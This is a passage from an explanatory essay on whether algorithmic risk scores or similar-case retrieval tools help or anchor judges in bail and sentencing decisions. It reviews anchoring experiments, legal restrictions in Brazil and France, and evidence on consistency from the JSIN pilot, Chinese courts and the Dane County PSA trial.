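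However, the Commission kept gender in the formula against the reviewers' advice. The critics could change much about the tool but could not stop it, because the legislature had ordered the Commission in 2010 to produce one.

### Judges who ignored their tool

Pennsylvania's tool went into use in July 2020. It adds up points for things like age, gender and earlier convictions, giving five points to anyone under 21 and none to anyone over 49. The judge sees only a small box, which reads "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report that might support an alternative sentence.

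Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". Several did not know where it appeared on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that it existed. The Commission's own figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

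Some judges held the principled view. About half worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and one told Pruss that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But these were usually secondary reasons. Most judges found the tool unhelpful because they had settled habits about ordering reports and often learned little from the reports. A small majority supported risk scores at some stage of the criminal process, and one judge defended the tools despite their biases, saying "it's better than individuals". Over half wanted other information when sentencing, such as which sentences reduce reoffending.

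The interviews are therefore weak evidence that judges reject risk scores on principle, and they show little about how judges would treat a score they could see. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, though she thinks those who did were unusually interested in such tools. Her own conclusion is the practical one that a decade of work and public money produced something that changed nothing, while letting the state appear to have acted. That argument could apply to retrieval too, since Canada's judges showed little interest in the system Doob built for them, but it would not count against a tool that judges found useful.

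### Guidelines, appeals and narrower detention laws

Critics of the tools also have to explain how else to deal with judges who treat similar people differently. Robinson and Koepke (2021) write that jurisdictions have powerful ways to reform bail with or without risk scores. Pruss favours ending cash bail and releasing elderly prisoners, measures that do not depend on each judge's cooperation.

For sentencing, the usual alternative is a public guideline, which states what sentence a crime should normally receive. The body that writes it can set more lenient sentences than judges have given in the past, whereas a predicted sentence only projects past practice forward. Judges also seem to take guidelines seriously. Nearly all the judges in Pruss's study said they followed Pennsylvania's guidelines, although some resented them, and Starr notes that federal judges still give their advisory guidelines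 heavy weight.

But guidelines leave plenty of disparity, as the gaps that TRAC found between federal judges suggest. A guideline also gives the judge a number, so it too risks anchoring the decision. It can replace a predicted sentence fairly well, but it is less able to replace a list of similar cases, which helps with choices that the guideline leaves open.

Appeals can correct outlying decisions, and the civil-rights groups want fast appeals for anyone held before trial. An appeal court can correct a legal mistake without looking at other sentences, but it can't decide that 84 months is too long for a robbery like Ellis's without some idea of what similar robbers received. It would be odd to keep similar cases from the trial judge while the appeal court relies on them.

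Narrower detention laws are the most promising of these alternatives for bail, because they reduce the number of cases in which judges can disagree. In New York City, where judges could set bail in 34% of cases in 2024, two judges with the same 1,000 cases could disagree about bail in at most about 340 of them. The civil-rights groups would go further and allow detention only after a hearing at which the prosecution proves a substantial risk of deliberate flight or, where the law permits, a credible danger to a particular person. This comes closest to judging people by their own conduct, since a threat against a witness would count but membership of a high-risk group would not.

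The drawback is that some people who were not a foreseeable danger to any particular person will go free and hurt someone. Laws like New York's also sort people mainly by charge, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges already relied too heavily on the charge. Judges also still have to make predictions in the remaining cases.

The 2018 statement also includes a compromise for places that keep their tools. Courts could use a score to recommend release but never detention. Anyone not recommended for release would get a full hearing, where the judge need not see the score. Defendants could then benefit from a low score without a high one counting against them in front of the judge.

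### Legal limits in Brazil and France

Brazil has made part of this view a rule. Its National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees every Brazilian court except the Supreme Federal Court. The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* forbids courts to develop or use AI that evaluates people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as part of the reasoning for judicial decisions. The ban plainly covers a machine-learned risk score. It would probably cover the PSA as well, though someone might argue that adding up nine factors is not AI. Judges may still make such predictions themselves, so the reply to Starr applies here too.

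The same resolution treats similar-case retrieval differently. It classes software that finds relevant precedents, or detects patterns in decisions and departures from them, as low risk, provided that it does not replace human judgment. Software that reaches conclusions about how the law or precedents apply to particular facts is high risk and requires regular audits and continuous monitoring. Software that predicts a sentence probably belongs in the high-risk group. Brazil's courts had a year to bring existing systems into line. The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* later changed the membership of the committee that supervises the rules, but did not change the ban.

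France's limit protects judges rather than defendants. Article 33 of its justice reform law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison. The ban does not cover risk scores about defendants or retrieval that shows past judgments without profiling the judges, but it would stop a tool from telling a lawyer how a named judge usually sentences robbers. TRAC's comparisons of named American judges would probably be illegal in France. The French rule is therefore an awkward precedent for people who would rather reduce disparity through guidelines and appeals, since they too need to know how far judges differ.

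## Whether past cases anchor judges more or less than scores

Guidelines, past sentences and risk scores all give judges a number before they choose their own, so any of them may anchor the decision. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen 65 gave higher estimates, although they could see that the number came from a wheel.

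A list of past sentences seems more likely than a risk score to anchor a judge, because the sentences are already in months. But past sentences are also relevant information, so moving toward them is not always a mistake.

### Two theories of anchoring

Psychologists have two leading explanations for anchoring. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, favours selective accessibility. A judge who considers whether five years is the right sentence for a rape first tests the idea that it is. That brings to mind facts that would justify five years, such as the defendant's use of force, and those facts are still uppermost in the judge's mind when choosing a sentence. Englich and her colleagues tested this by having legal professionals consider a high or a low sentence, then sort words as incriminating or exculpatory. Those who had considered the high sentence sorted the incriminating words much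 faster.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed the other explanation, scale distortion, in which an anchor changes how large other numbers seem but not how the judge views the crime. Three years sounds short to a judge who has just thought about ten, so a judge who considers a crime moderately serious picks a larger number to express the same opinion. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) think this explanation fits their experiments better. New judges in New York awarded an injured plaintiff a median of $100,000, while the median was $250,000 among others who were told that the law capped such awards at $750,000. The cap was too high to limit any of them, but it made small awards seem too low.

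Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, conclude that the evidence does not favour either selective accessibility or scale distortion, and that each may explain part of the effect. Which theory is right matters for designing an aid. If selective accessibility is right, reading an 84-month case makes Ellis's judge notice what the two robberies share, and deliberately looking for differences should help. If scale distortion is right, thinking more about the facts will do little, because the judge's view of the facts is not what needs correcting, and the judge needs better numbers to compare with instead.

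### Measuring the pull

The weight on the aid is the share of the distance from the judge's own first figure to the aid's figure that the final decision moves:

weight on the aid = (first figure − final sentence) / (first figure − aid's figure)

Suppose a judge first thinks of 36 months, sees an aid showing 24, and gives 30. The judge moved 6 of the 12 months toward the aid's figure, so the weight is 6 / 12, or 0.5. A judge who ignores the aid has a weight of 0, and one who adopts its figure has a weight of 1. A negative weight means that the judge moved away from the aid's figure. The measure is unreliable when the judge's first figure is close to the aid's. For example, a judge who goes from 25 months to 22 after seeing 24 has a weight of 3.

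Most anchoring experiments don't ask for an initial estimate. They show different numbers to different groups, so the nearest equivalent of a weight is the gap between the groups' answers divided by the gap between the numbers they saw. Rachlinski and his colleagues asked Ohio judges to compensate a man who had lost an arm. The plaintiff mentioned that someone like him had won an award on a television court show, and the judges learned that they had ruled the remark irrelevant. The median award was $500,000 when he said the televised award was $150,000, and $1 million when he said it was $10 million. The median awards differed by $500,000 and the anchors by $9.85 million, so the weight is about 0.05. The median award still doubled with the larger anchor, because an extreme number can change an award more than a sensible one even when judges give it less weight.

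### How strongly numbers pull in legal decisions

Bystranowski and his colleagues combined 29 experiments on legal decisions, with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were legal professionals or law students. In experiments that compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, the average effect was d = 0.58, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If sentences for some crime had a standard deviation of 12 months, an effect of that size would move the average sentence by about seven months. In experiments that compared a high number with a low one, d was 0.91.

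These figures are probably too high. The pattern of results suggests that researchers left small studies with weak effects unpublished, and correcting for this lowers the two averages to 0.40 and 0.62. The effect is still substantial, about five months in the example. More than two-thirds of the measured effects came from civil cases, mostly about damages, which often have no upper limit. Effects in criminal cases were somewhat smaller, though the difference could be due to chance.

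Expertise did little to reduce the effect. Compared with groups that saw no number, the effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople, a difference that again could be due to chance. More surprisingly, relevance also made little difference. Numbers that a court ought to consider, such as past awards in similar cases, had an average effect of 0.59, against 0.52 for irrelevant ones. If people were mainly learning from the numbers, the relevant ones should have had a much larger effect.

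*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) reports experiments by Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack with German legal professionals, including the most famous test of an irrelevant number. Junior lawyers read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They threw dice, loaded to total three or nine, and wrote the result into the file as the prosecutor's demand in months of probation. Those who threw a nine gave longer sentences, although 79% of the participants said the number was not relevant to their decision. Bystranowski and his colleagues list this experiment with 52 participants and an effect of 0.80. Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, also gave harsher sentences when they saw a higher demand, even though the researchers had openly described it as random.

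Both experiments used short written cases with no real sentences at stake, so judges may not be as suggestible at work. In *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) found a similar effect in court records from Cook County, Illinois. In the ten days after sentencing somebody for first-degree murder, judges gave other defendants sentences 97 days (13%) longer than the records of colleagues in the same courthouse would predict. He says the result is consistent with anchoring, but he cannot rule out some other psychological explanations.

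Rachlinski and his colleagues found an effect in the same direction in an experiment. Newly appointed American military judges gave 8.5 years for a manslaughter when they sentenced it first, and 6.7 years when they had just sentenced a man for threatening someone with an unloaded gun. In Arizona and the Netherlands, the order changed only the sentence for the lesser crime, which was longer when it came after the manslaughter.

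So the last few cases on the docket anchor a judge even without a decision aid, and a good list of similar cases might displace a worse influence. But the Cook County effect was about twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race or in the seriousness of the charge. A retrieval system selects cases for their resemblance to the defendant's, so its examples may anchor judges more strongly than a random number would.

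### Lists with light or harsh sentences

The most direct test of retrieval is the law-student experiment by Wang and colleagues. They recruited 94 people who held or were studying for advanced degrees in criminal law, most of whom had passed China's national judicial examination, and excluded five who finished too quickly to have taken the task seriously. Each of the remaining 89 sentenced the defendants in four real cases: an injury, a robbery, a rape and a murder. The researchers stated the crime and the relevant law, so the participants only had to choose the punishment.

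Each case came with a list of six similar ones. The team had sorted 30 candidates by severity of sentence and divided them into light, middle and harsh sets of ten. The light list had three cases each from the light and middle sets, the harsh list had three each from the middle and harsh sets, and the mixed list had two from each of the three sets. The computer chose a list at random for each student and each case. The averages below are in months.

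| Crime | Court's actual sentence | Light list | Mixed list | Harsh list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 42 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 39 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 156 | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

Compared with the mixed list, the harsh list raised the average sentence by 34% for the robbery, 14% for the rape and 20% for the murder. All three increases were statistically significant. The light lists had no significant effect on any of the four crimes.

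Lenient examples may still affect sentences. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect, and the robbery and rape averages did fall by about four months. The harshest ten cases may also have been further from the middle than the lightest ten, since a few sentences can be very long but none can be less than zero. The result for harsh examples is more secure, because Wang and his colleagues made 12 comparisons and six passed the usual 5% test, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

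In the injury case, by contrast, ten students chose supervision or detention, the lightest penalties available, instead of a prison term. None of them had seen the light list, four had seen the mixed one and six the harsh one. In interviews, all ten said that the past cases had influenced them. Some had noticed that the people in those cases did something worse and still got less than a year, and concluded that this defendant should get even less. Retrieval is meant to encourage such comparisons, which here moved some students away from the numbers.

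The experiment has other limits. The participants had little or no experience of sentencing, and the researchers chose crimes with wide sentencing ranges, which left plenty of room for the lists to influence the sentences. Every group saw a list, so the results show that a harsh list and a mixed one lead to different sentences, but not whether a mixed list changes the sentences people would give without one. Participants also gave no sentence before seeing the list, so we don't know how much weight they gave it.

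### Precedents that hardly mattered

Real judges reacted much less to past cases in a larger experiment. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann (2021) had 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States spend up to 55 minutes on an appeal from an international criminal court. Spamann randomly assigned each judge one of three precedents, a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant, and a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. The precedent had a barely detectable effect. Spamann's best estimate is that it mattered less than the defendant's legally irrelevant traits or the sentence anchor, though it could have mattered slightly more.

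The Chinese judges in this project seem to be an exception. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave 48 judges from Zhejiang province the appeal of a general convicted of helping another army commit war crimes. The judges had to decide whether substantial help was enough for a conviction, or whether he must have directed his aid specifically at the crimes. Two of the three precedents were weak, because a lawyer could easily explain them away. The third acquitted an officer who had done almost exactly the same thing. Of the 38 judges given a weak precedent, 32 upheld the conviction, and it hardly mattered which side the precedent favoured. Only four of the ten judges given the strong precedent upheld the conviction.

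The judges spent more than three times as long on the precedent as on the statute, yet only 14 of the 48 mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and six of those declined to follow it. Chinese courts have long discouraged judges from citing ordinary past judgments as authority, so their training would lead them to leave it out. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the opposite mismatch in an earlier American experiment. Judges discussed a weak precedent in their reasons, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. The defendant's irrelevant traits changed the rate of upheld convictions by 45%, and no judge mentioned them. Written reasons are therefore poor evidence of whether a past case influenced a judge.

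The American and Chinese results may differ simply because the American study used only weak precedents, which had no effect in China either. The Chinese result is harder to reconcile with the seven-country one, which included a strong precedent. Ten judges is a very small sample, and if two of the six who reversed had not, the gap between strong and weak precedents would have fallen from 44 percentage points to 24. The seven-country study is larger and deserves more weight, so the true effect of a strong precedent is probably smaller than it looked in Zhejiang.

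These results are compatible with the experiment with tilted lists. A precedent gives a yes-or-no answer to a legal question, whereas participants in the list experiment saw six sentences in months and had to choose a number of months themselves. Judges with a firm view of a general's guilt may have none on whether a robbery deserves 37 months or 50. In Spamann's experiment, the sentence anchor was the closest equivalent to a retrieved sentence, and its estimated effect was larger than the precedent's. Students may also be more suggestible than judges, but other experiments found only a small gap between laypeople and professionals, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

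### How a risk score pulls

The 8 out of 10 on Ellis's screen is not a number of months, so a judge cannot adopt it or move halfway toward it. It therefore has no weight on the aid as defined above. It is also likely to be a weak anchor. In an experiment Englich describes, people compared the height of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate with a number before making an estimate. The number affected estimates of the gate's width less than estimates of its height. If switching from height to width weakens the effect, switching from a risk category to months should weaken it too.

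A score can still lengthen a sentence by leading the judge to give risk more weight. Suppose Ellis's judge thinks the robbery itself deserves 40 months and adds a month for every five percentage points of rearrest risk above 30%. The judge guesses that Ellis's risk is 55% and gives 45 months. The score is also 55%, but seeing it makes the risk seem more important and more certain, so the judge now adds a month for every two points and gives 52.5 months. The sentence rises by seven and a half months even though the judge's estimate was already right and did not change.

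Starr's law students behaved roughly like this when they saw risk scores for the two jewel thieves. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested the mechanism directly in a 2021 experiment in which 2,140 laypeople made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Risk scores made people's release decisions more sensitive to increases in perceived risk. In the loan decisions, people became more risk-averse and granted less aid. These shifts worked against the benefit of better predictions. The experiment shows that a more accurate forecast need not produce a better decision, but the participants were not officials, so the size of the effect in a courtroom is uncertain.

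It is still unclear whether a list of past cases changes sentences more than a risk score does. In Starr's study, scores raised the riskier thief's sentence by about ten months, or roughly a sixth of the average. In the study by Wang and his colleagues, harsh lists raised sentences by between a seventh and a third. Comparing these effects is far too rough a way to rank the designs, because Starr compared a score with no score, Wang and his colleagues compared a harsh list with a mixed one, and the crimes, countries and participants all differed. A list is the stronger anchor in the strict sense, because it contains numbers the judge can copy.

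The distinction is also weaker when a score comes with advice. A local matrix that recommends cash bail, like a predicted sentence, gives its output in the same terms as the decision, so the judge can simply accept it. The worry that Shanghai's prosecutors cling to the first figure on the 206 system's screen concerns this direct kind of anchoring. A judge may also follow a recommendation because it offers protection from blame if something goes wrong, which is a different motive and would need a different remedy.

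### Learning or undue pull

The size of a judge's movement toward an anchor does not alone show whether the judge has made a mistake. Moving toward a number rolled on dice is a mistake, but a judge who moves toward the sentences in well-matched cases may have learned something.

Suppose a judge wants to know what colleagues usually give for a robbery like Ellis's. The judge's own guess is typically 12 months off, and the median of a good list of cases is typically 6 months off, with independent errors that are as likely to be high as low. The best estimate gives the list a weight of 12² / (12² + 6²), which is 0.8, so a judge who moves only halfway from the guess to the median gives the list too little weight. If the cases match so badly that the list is typically 24 months off, the best weight falls to 0.2, and moving halfway is too much. The calculation helps estimate the usual sentence,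 but it can't settle Ryberg's question of whether that sentence is just.

By this standard, the students with harsh lists were not obviously irrational. They had good reason to rely on the cases because they had little experience and nobody told them that the researchers had skewed the selection. For the rape and the murder, the harsh list brought their average closest to the real court's sentence. For the robbery, their average exceeded the court's 42 months. The main fault lay in the lists, since anyone who learns sensibly from an unrepresentative sample will reach a skewed answer. A court should therefore worry at least as much about how the software picks cases as about how suggestible its judges are.

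Judges may not discount a bad match after reading the court's reasons, though advocates of retrieval rely on them to do so. Englich and a colleague varied the quality of the defence's arguments in the shoplifting case. Participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones, but the prosecutor's number affected their sentences and the quality of the arguments did not. A judge may take a court's reasons more seriously than an advocate's arguments. Still, a judge who understands why a number doesn't apply may be influenced by it anyway.

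### Recording a first figure

The obvious remedy is to make judges commit to a decision before they see the aid. Ellis's judge would have to enter a provisional sentence and the main reasons for it before opening the list. Both theories of anchoring suggest this should help, because the judge would have gone through the facts before a number could influence the search, and settled on a scale before the aid could distort it. The court could also calculate how much weight the judge gave the aid, which it otherwise cannot know.

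An experiment on the order of speeches offers indirect support. In German trials the prosecutor usually proposes a sentence first. When Englich and her colleagues let the defence go first, with a demand of one month, it no longer mattered whether the prosecutor asked for three months or nine. An early number can evidently weaken the effect of a later one. But it does so partly by acting as an anchor itself, and Englich accepts that judges would then probably lean toward the defence. A judge's own first figure is a more defensible anchor than either side's, although cases the judge heard that week may have influenced it.

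A judge who writes down a sentence before seeing the list of similar cases may move less toward the list, which protects defendants from a bad list but also keeps a good one from helping them. Suppose a severe judge starts at 84 months and a representative list has a median of 48. If the judge gives the median a weight of 0.5, the sentence falls to 66 months. If writing down the 84 makes the judge more attached to it and cuts that weight to 0.2, the sentence falls only to about 77. Writing down a first figure is probably worthwhile where nobody has checked how the software selects cases, and less clearly so where someone has.

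Simply telling judges to beware of anchors is cheaper, but Rachlinski and his colleagues cite studies in which warnings did little.

### Showing a range

Another proposal is to replace the single number with a range, on the theory that several numbers will pull judges in different directions. Rachlinski and his colleagues tested something close to this with the Ohio judges. Half of them also read about three past awards: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1.05 million for a lost leg and crippling back pain, and $11 million for paralysis with severe brain damage. The median awards for the lost arm are shown below.

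| Award the plaintiff mentioned | Judges who saw no past awards | Judges who saw three past awards |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| No figure | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The past awards removed the high anchor's effect on the median, but the low anchor still lowered it by $250,000. The past awards also raised the award when the plaintiff had mentioned no figure. Rachlinski and his colleagues consider this an unintended effect and call the remedy only partly successful. A more charitable reading is that the judges learned from the closest example, since losing a leg is comparable to losing an arm and the court in that case awarded about $1 million. The experiment cannot show which reading is right because it did not vary the examples.

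If the software shows a range, its designers also have to choose which numbers mark the ends. The five sentences on Ellis's list are 36, 42, 48, 60 and 84 months. A screen that showed only "36 to 84" would suggest a middle of 60, a year above the median, because one unusual case sets the top. Dropping the highest and lowest gives 42 to 60, with a middle of 51. Judges may also treat the top of a range as a guide, as the New York judges did with a distant cap. Showing all five sentences in order, with the median marked, avoids most of these problems. This helps only if the five are typical of the matching cases, so the software should draw them from across the whole spread.

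Neither remedy does much to limit the influence of risk scores, which depends on how much importance a judge gives to risk. In sentencing, a better safeguard would be for the judge to decide what range the crime deserves before seeing the score. If Ellis's judge settles on 42 to 60 months, the score can change the sentence by at most 18 months, however alarming the label. In bail decisions, the judge could similarly decide how high a risk would justify detention before seeing the defendant's score.

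## Whether either design makes decisions more consistent

Consistency here means that different judges would make similar decisions in like cases. Judges' tendency to move toward a number they are shown is also the main reason to expect a decision aid to make them more consistent. If a harsh judge and a lenient one both move toward the same figure, their sentences end up closer together.

A court can become more consistent without becoming more accurate or more just. If three bail judges all jail a man who would have come back to court, their decisions are consistent but mistaken. Sentencing judges can likewise agree on a term that is far too long, which was Ryberg's objection to predicted sentences.

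### When judges see the same figure

The effect on consistency depends on the weight on the aid, w, which is how far a judge moves from their own figure toward the aid's. The final sentence is:

final sentence = (1 − w) × judge's own figure + w × aid's figure

If every judge has the same w and sees the same figure, the second part is identical for all of them, so the gap between any two judges' sentences shrinks to 1 − w times its original size. The table shows this for three judges who would give 24, 36 and 48 months for the same robbery, with w = 0.5.

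| | No aid | All see 36 | All see 60 | Each sees cases that match their own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 24 | 30 | 42 | 24 |
| Middle judge | 36 | 36 | 48 | 36 |
| Severe judge | 48 | 42 | 54 | 48 |
| **Gap, lenient to severe** | 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| **Average** | 36 | 36 | 48 | 36 |

A shared figure of either 36 or 60 halves the gap, but 36 leaves the average sentence unchanged, while 60 adds a year to it. Even a random number would make these judges more consistent, as long as they all saw the same one. A court that checks only the spread could therefore mistake a harmful aid for a good one.

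In the last column the gain disappears because each judge finds cases that confirm what they already thought. This could easily happen if the system lets judges decide what "similar" means, as Donohue recommends. A severe judge might search by the knife and the earlier robbery, and a lenient one by the defendant's age and guilty plea. Even JSIN can give two judges different figures for the same case if only one of them counts probation sentences.

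If the lists differ only by chance, some of the gain survives:

spread with the aid = √[ (1 − w)² × s² + w² × a² ]

Here s is the standard deviation of the judges' own figures and a is that of the figures on their lists. For the three judges, s is 12 months. With a shared list, a is 0 and the spread falls to 6 months. If the lists vary as much as the judges do, the spread falls only to about 8.5 months. If a exceeds about 21 months, the aid makes the judges less consistent than they were without it.

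The gap between sentences can also widen if judges give the same figure different weight. Suppose three judges would impose 24, 36 and 48 months on their own, and all see a figure of 60 months. If the lenient judge ignores it, the middle one moves halfway towards it and the severe one adopts it, the sentences become 24, 48 and 60 months. The gap between the lowest and highest grows from 24 months to 36.

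### What a shared risk score can change

A risk score does not fit this model directly because it is not measured in months. It gives every judge the same forecast, which makes their decisions more consistent only if their own forecasts would have differed.

A risk score can make bail decisions more consistent when judges disagree about a defendant's risk, but not when they disagree about how much risk justifies detention. Three judges who would all detain anyone with a risk above 40% might guess a defendant's risk at 20%, 35% and 50%. Only the third would detain him, but if all three accept a score of 35%, they will all release him. If the judges instead agree that the risk is 35% but would detain people above 25%, 40% and 55%, the first will detain him and the other two will release him, with or without the score.

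Judges probably disagree both about who is risky and about which errors are worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe severe and lenient judges as people who fear different errors. But in New York, Kleinberg and his colleagues found that stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, which suggests that they also differed about who was risky. A score could reduce the disagreement about risk. A local matrix that turns scores into recommendations could reduce both kinds of disagreement, if judges followed it.

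### How much disagreement an aid could remove

The Harris County study of whether magistrates already follow simple rules gives some idea of how much room there is for improvement. The magistrates never hear the same case, so Manchanda and colleagues matched a case decided by one magistrate with two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one decided by a different magistrate. They drew about 1,000 such sets for each pair of magistrates. Their similarity measure gave extra weight to factors such as offence type and the defendant's age.

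Magistrates agreed with themselves 76% of the time and with colleagues about 55% of the time, so an aid that made the whole bench decide like a single magistrate would raise agreement between colleagues only to about 76%. The remaining 24% comes partly from magistrates' own day-to-day inconsistency and partly from cases that were less alike than the records suggested.

The team compares the 55% figure to random guessing, but magistrates in the full data refused a personal bond (release without paying cash up front) in 82.5% of cases. Two magistrates who refused at that rate at random would still agree about 71% of the time. The 55% figure therefore probably depends partly on how the team drew its matched cases. The gap between 76% and 55% is more reliable because both percentages come from the same sets.

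Age was an important factor in the rules of all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants was important for 19, but the other factors varied a good deal. Simple decision trees that reproduced one magistrate's rulings with an error rate of about 6% did far worse on the cases of two colleagues. For another pair of magistrates, the team's models gave opposite answers in 305 of 326 cases where the defendant was 24 or younger, faced a charge of assaulting a family member and had at most one earlier warrant. Disagreements this specific are useful because a chief judge could raise them with the two magistrates without buying any software.

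Judges may also agree because they all follow someone else, such as the prosecutor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research from 1975 in which bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a court like that, an aid that changes what prosecutors ask for may affect consistency more than one that only the judge sees. Shanghai's 206 system also affects prosecutors, but its higher acceptance rate measures agreement between judges and prosecutors, not among judges.

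### The federal test of sentencing statistics

The most suitable test of comparable-case statistics is a randomised pilot of JSIN in the American federal courts, described in U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Studies Use of Online Tool in Presentence Reports* (2023). The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for those courts, directed their research agency, the Federal Judicial Center, to run the pilot. The Center selected districts from the country's 94 and randomly assigned them to a pilot or control group.

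Probation officers in the 31 pilot districts included JSIN data in their presentence reports for two years, starting on 27 March 2023. A presentence report describes the defendant's criminal record, family, work, health and finances, and the judge receives it before the sentencing hearing. Officers in the control districts left the data out. The Center also planned to survey and interview judges, probation officers and lawyers.

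The design suits the question well. The officer supplies the figures, so judges do not have to look them up and have less chance to pick the settings they prefer. Random assignment also avoids the differences in case mix that make the Shanghai data hard to interpret.

There are still reasons to expect a small effect. Judges in the control districts could use JSIN whenever they liked. If the figures cut the spread between judges by 20%, but control judges looked them up in a quarter of their cases, the trial would show a difference of only about 15%. Every federal judge also starts from the guideline range, which has probably already produced some of the narrowing that a shared number can produce. And because the Center randomised whole districts, its sample is in one sense a few dozen districts rather than many thousands of sentences, so a new policy in one large prosecutor's office could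 shift the results.

The severity of sentences matters as well as their spread. If the reports used JSIN's default average, which leaves out probation, judges in the pilot districts may have become more consistent by sentencing more harshly.

The two years ended in March 2025. The Federal Judicial Center's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says the Center "continued its evaluation" of whether the data help to reduce sentencing disparities, and no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. When they do, they will cover only the effect of showing judges averages and medians. A list of five judgments with reasons might work better, because judges can see why the sentences differ, or worse, because they can more easily find a reason to set each judgment aside.

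### Similar cases and similar sentences in China

China would be the natural place to test case lists, since its judges must search for similar cases in some situations. However, researchers there have mostly measured how consistent published judgments are, without comparing judges who searched with judges who did not.

Chen (2024), in *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?*, used text analysis to compare 523 Chinese judgments. Cases that were more alike also had more similar reasoning. But neither similar facts nor similar reasoning was significantly associated with similar sentences, and Chen concludes that Chinese courts do not yet judge similar cases consistently. Larger collections of robbery and theft judgments show more consistency, though again more in the reasoning than in the sentences.

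Chen's result does not prove that sentences are arbitrary, because a weak measure of similarity can hide a real link between facts and punishment. The test depends on software identifying which cases are alike, which is hard because Chinese judgments use so many stock phrases. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software that drafts judgments, compares two versions of a theft judgment that differ in legally important facts. A common measure based on shared sequences of words scored their similarity at 0.70 out of 1, and another based on meaning scored it at 0.91. If the software rates nearly all theft judgments as similar, it cannot be used to check whether the truly similar ones got similar sentences.

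Stock phrases can also make reasoning look more consistent than it is. Two judges may copy the same paragraph about confession and remorse into their judgments and still give the confession very different weight. Chen's finding that similar cases have similar reasoning may partly reflect shared templates.

*Equality before the Law* (2021) measures consistency between regions without comparing texts. The ideal test would have judges in different regions decide the same cases independently, but this is unrealistic. The paper instead trains a separate model on each region's judgments, as a "virtual judge" for that region. It then gives all the models the same cases and measures how far their predicted prison terms differ. It uses prison terms because courts are less likely to be inconsistent about things like the charge.

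The method avoids comparing every case with every other, which would be very slow because ten regions with 10,000 cases each would produce about five billion pairs. It also avoids having to define similarity, which is difficult because one fact, such as self-defence, can make two nearly identical stories legally very different.

The method depends on accurate predictions from the virtual judges, but software is still poor at predicting prison terms. Two models may disagree because their regions punish differently or because one of the models is wrong. Training two models on separate halves of the same region's cases would show how much disagreement comes from error alone. Because the method compares regions, it would also miss differences between a severe judge and a lenient judge in the same court.

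None of this research can show whether similar-case retrieval makes judges' decisions more alike. The law-student experiment by Wang and his colleagues comes closest, and it gives a reason for caution. A system that showed harsh lists to some judges and mixed lists to others could lead them to different decisions when they would otherwise have agreed.

### One judge in Dane County

The evidence on risk scores comes from real courts. In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of the cases.

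The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases overall, usually by being more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to nearly 10 points. The recommendation therefore influenced the judge, but it seems to have prevented only about one in six disagreements.

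*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes a judge who sometimes follows a recommendation despite disagreeing with it. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability of doing so corresponds to w in the model of a shared figure. Suppose one judge would set cash bail in 20% of a group of similar cases and another in 50%. If both received the same recommendations and followed one in six of those they disagreed with, the gap between them would fall from 30 percentage points to 25.

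That figure is only an illustration. The trial had only one judge, as Raji and Liu point out, so it could not measure differences between judges. A second judge might have ignored the PSA or followed it much more closely, and either would change the result.

Raji and Liu also argue that the design may have weakened the judge's response. The judge saw scores only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to hold all defendants to the same standard might ignore a score that is missing half the time, or apply what they learned from the scores to the other half. Either reaction would make the experiment understate the effect of using the PSA for everyone. The experiment could also overstate that effect, because a judge who sees more scores also sees more of their mistakes and may come to trust them less. Raji and Liu suggest varying the share of cases in which different judges see a score. Doing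 this with enough judges would also show whether the scores make judges' decisions more consistent with one another.

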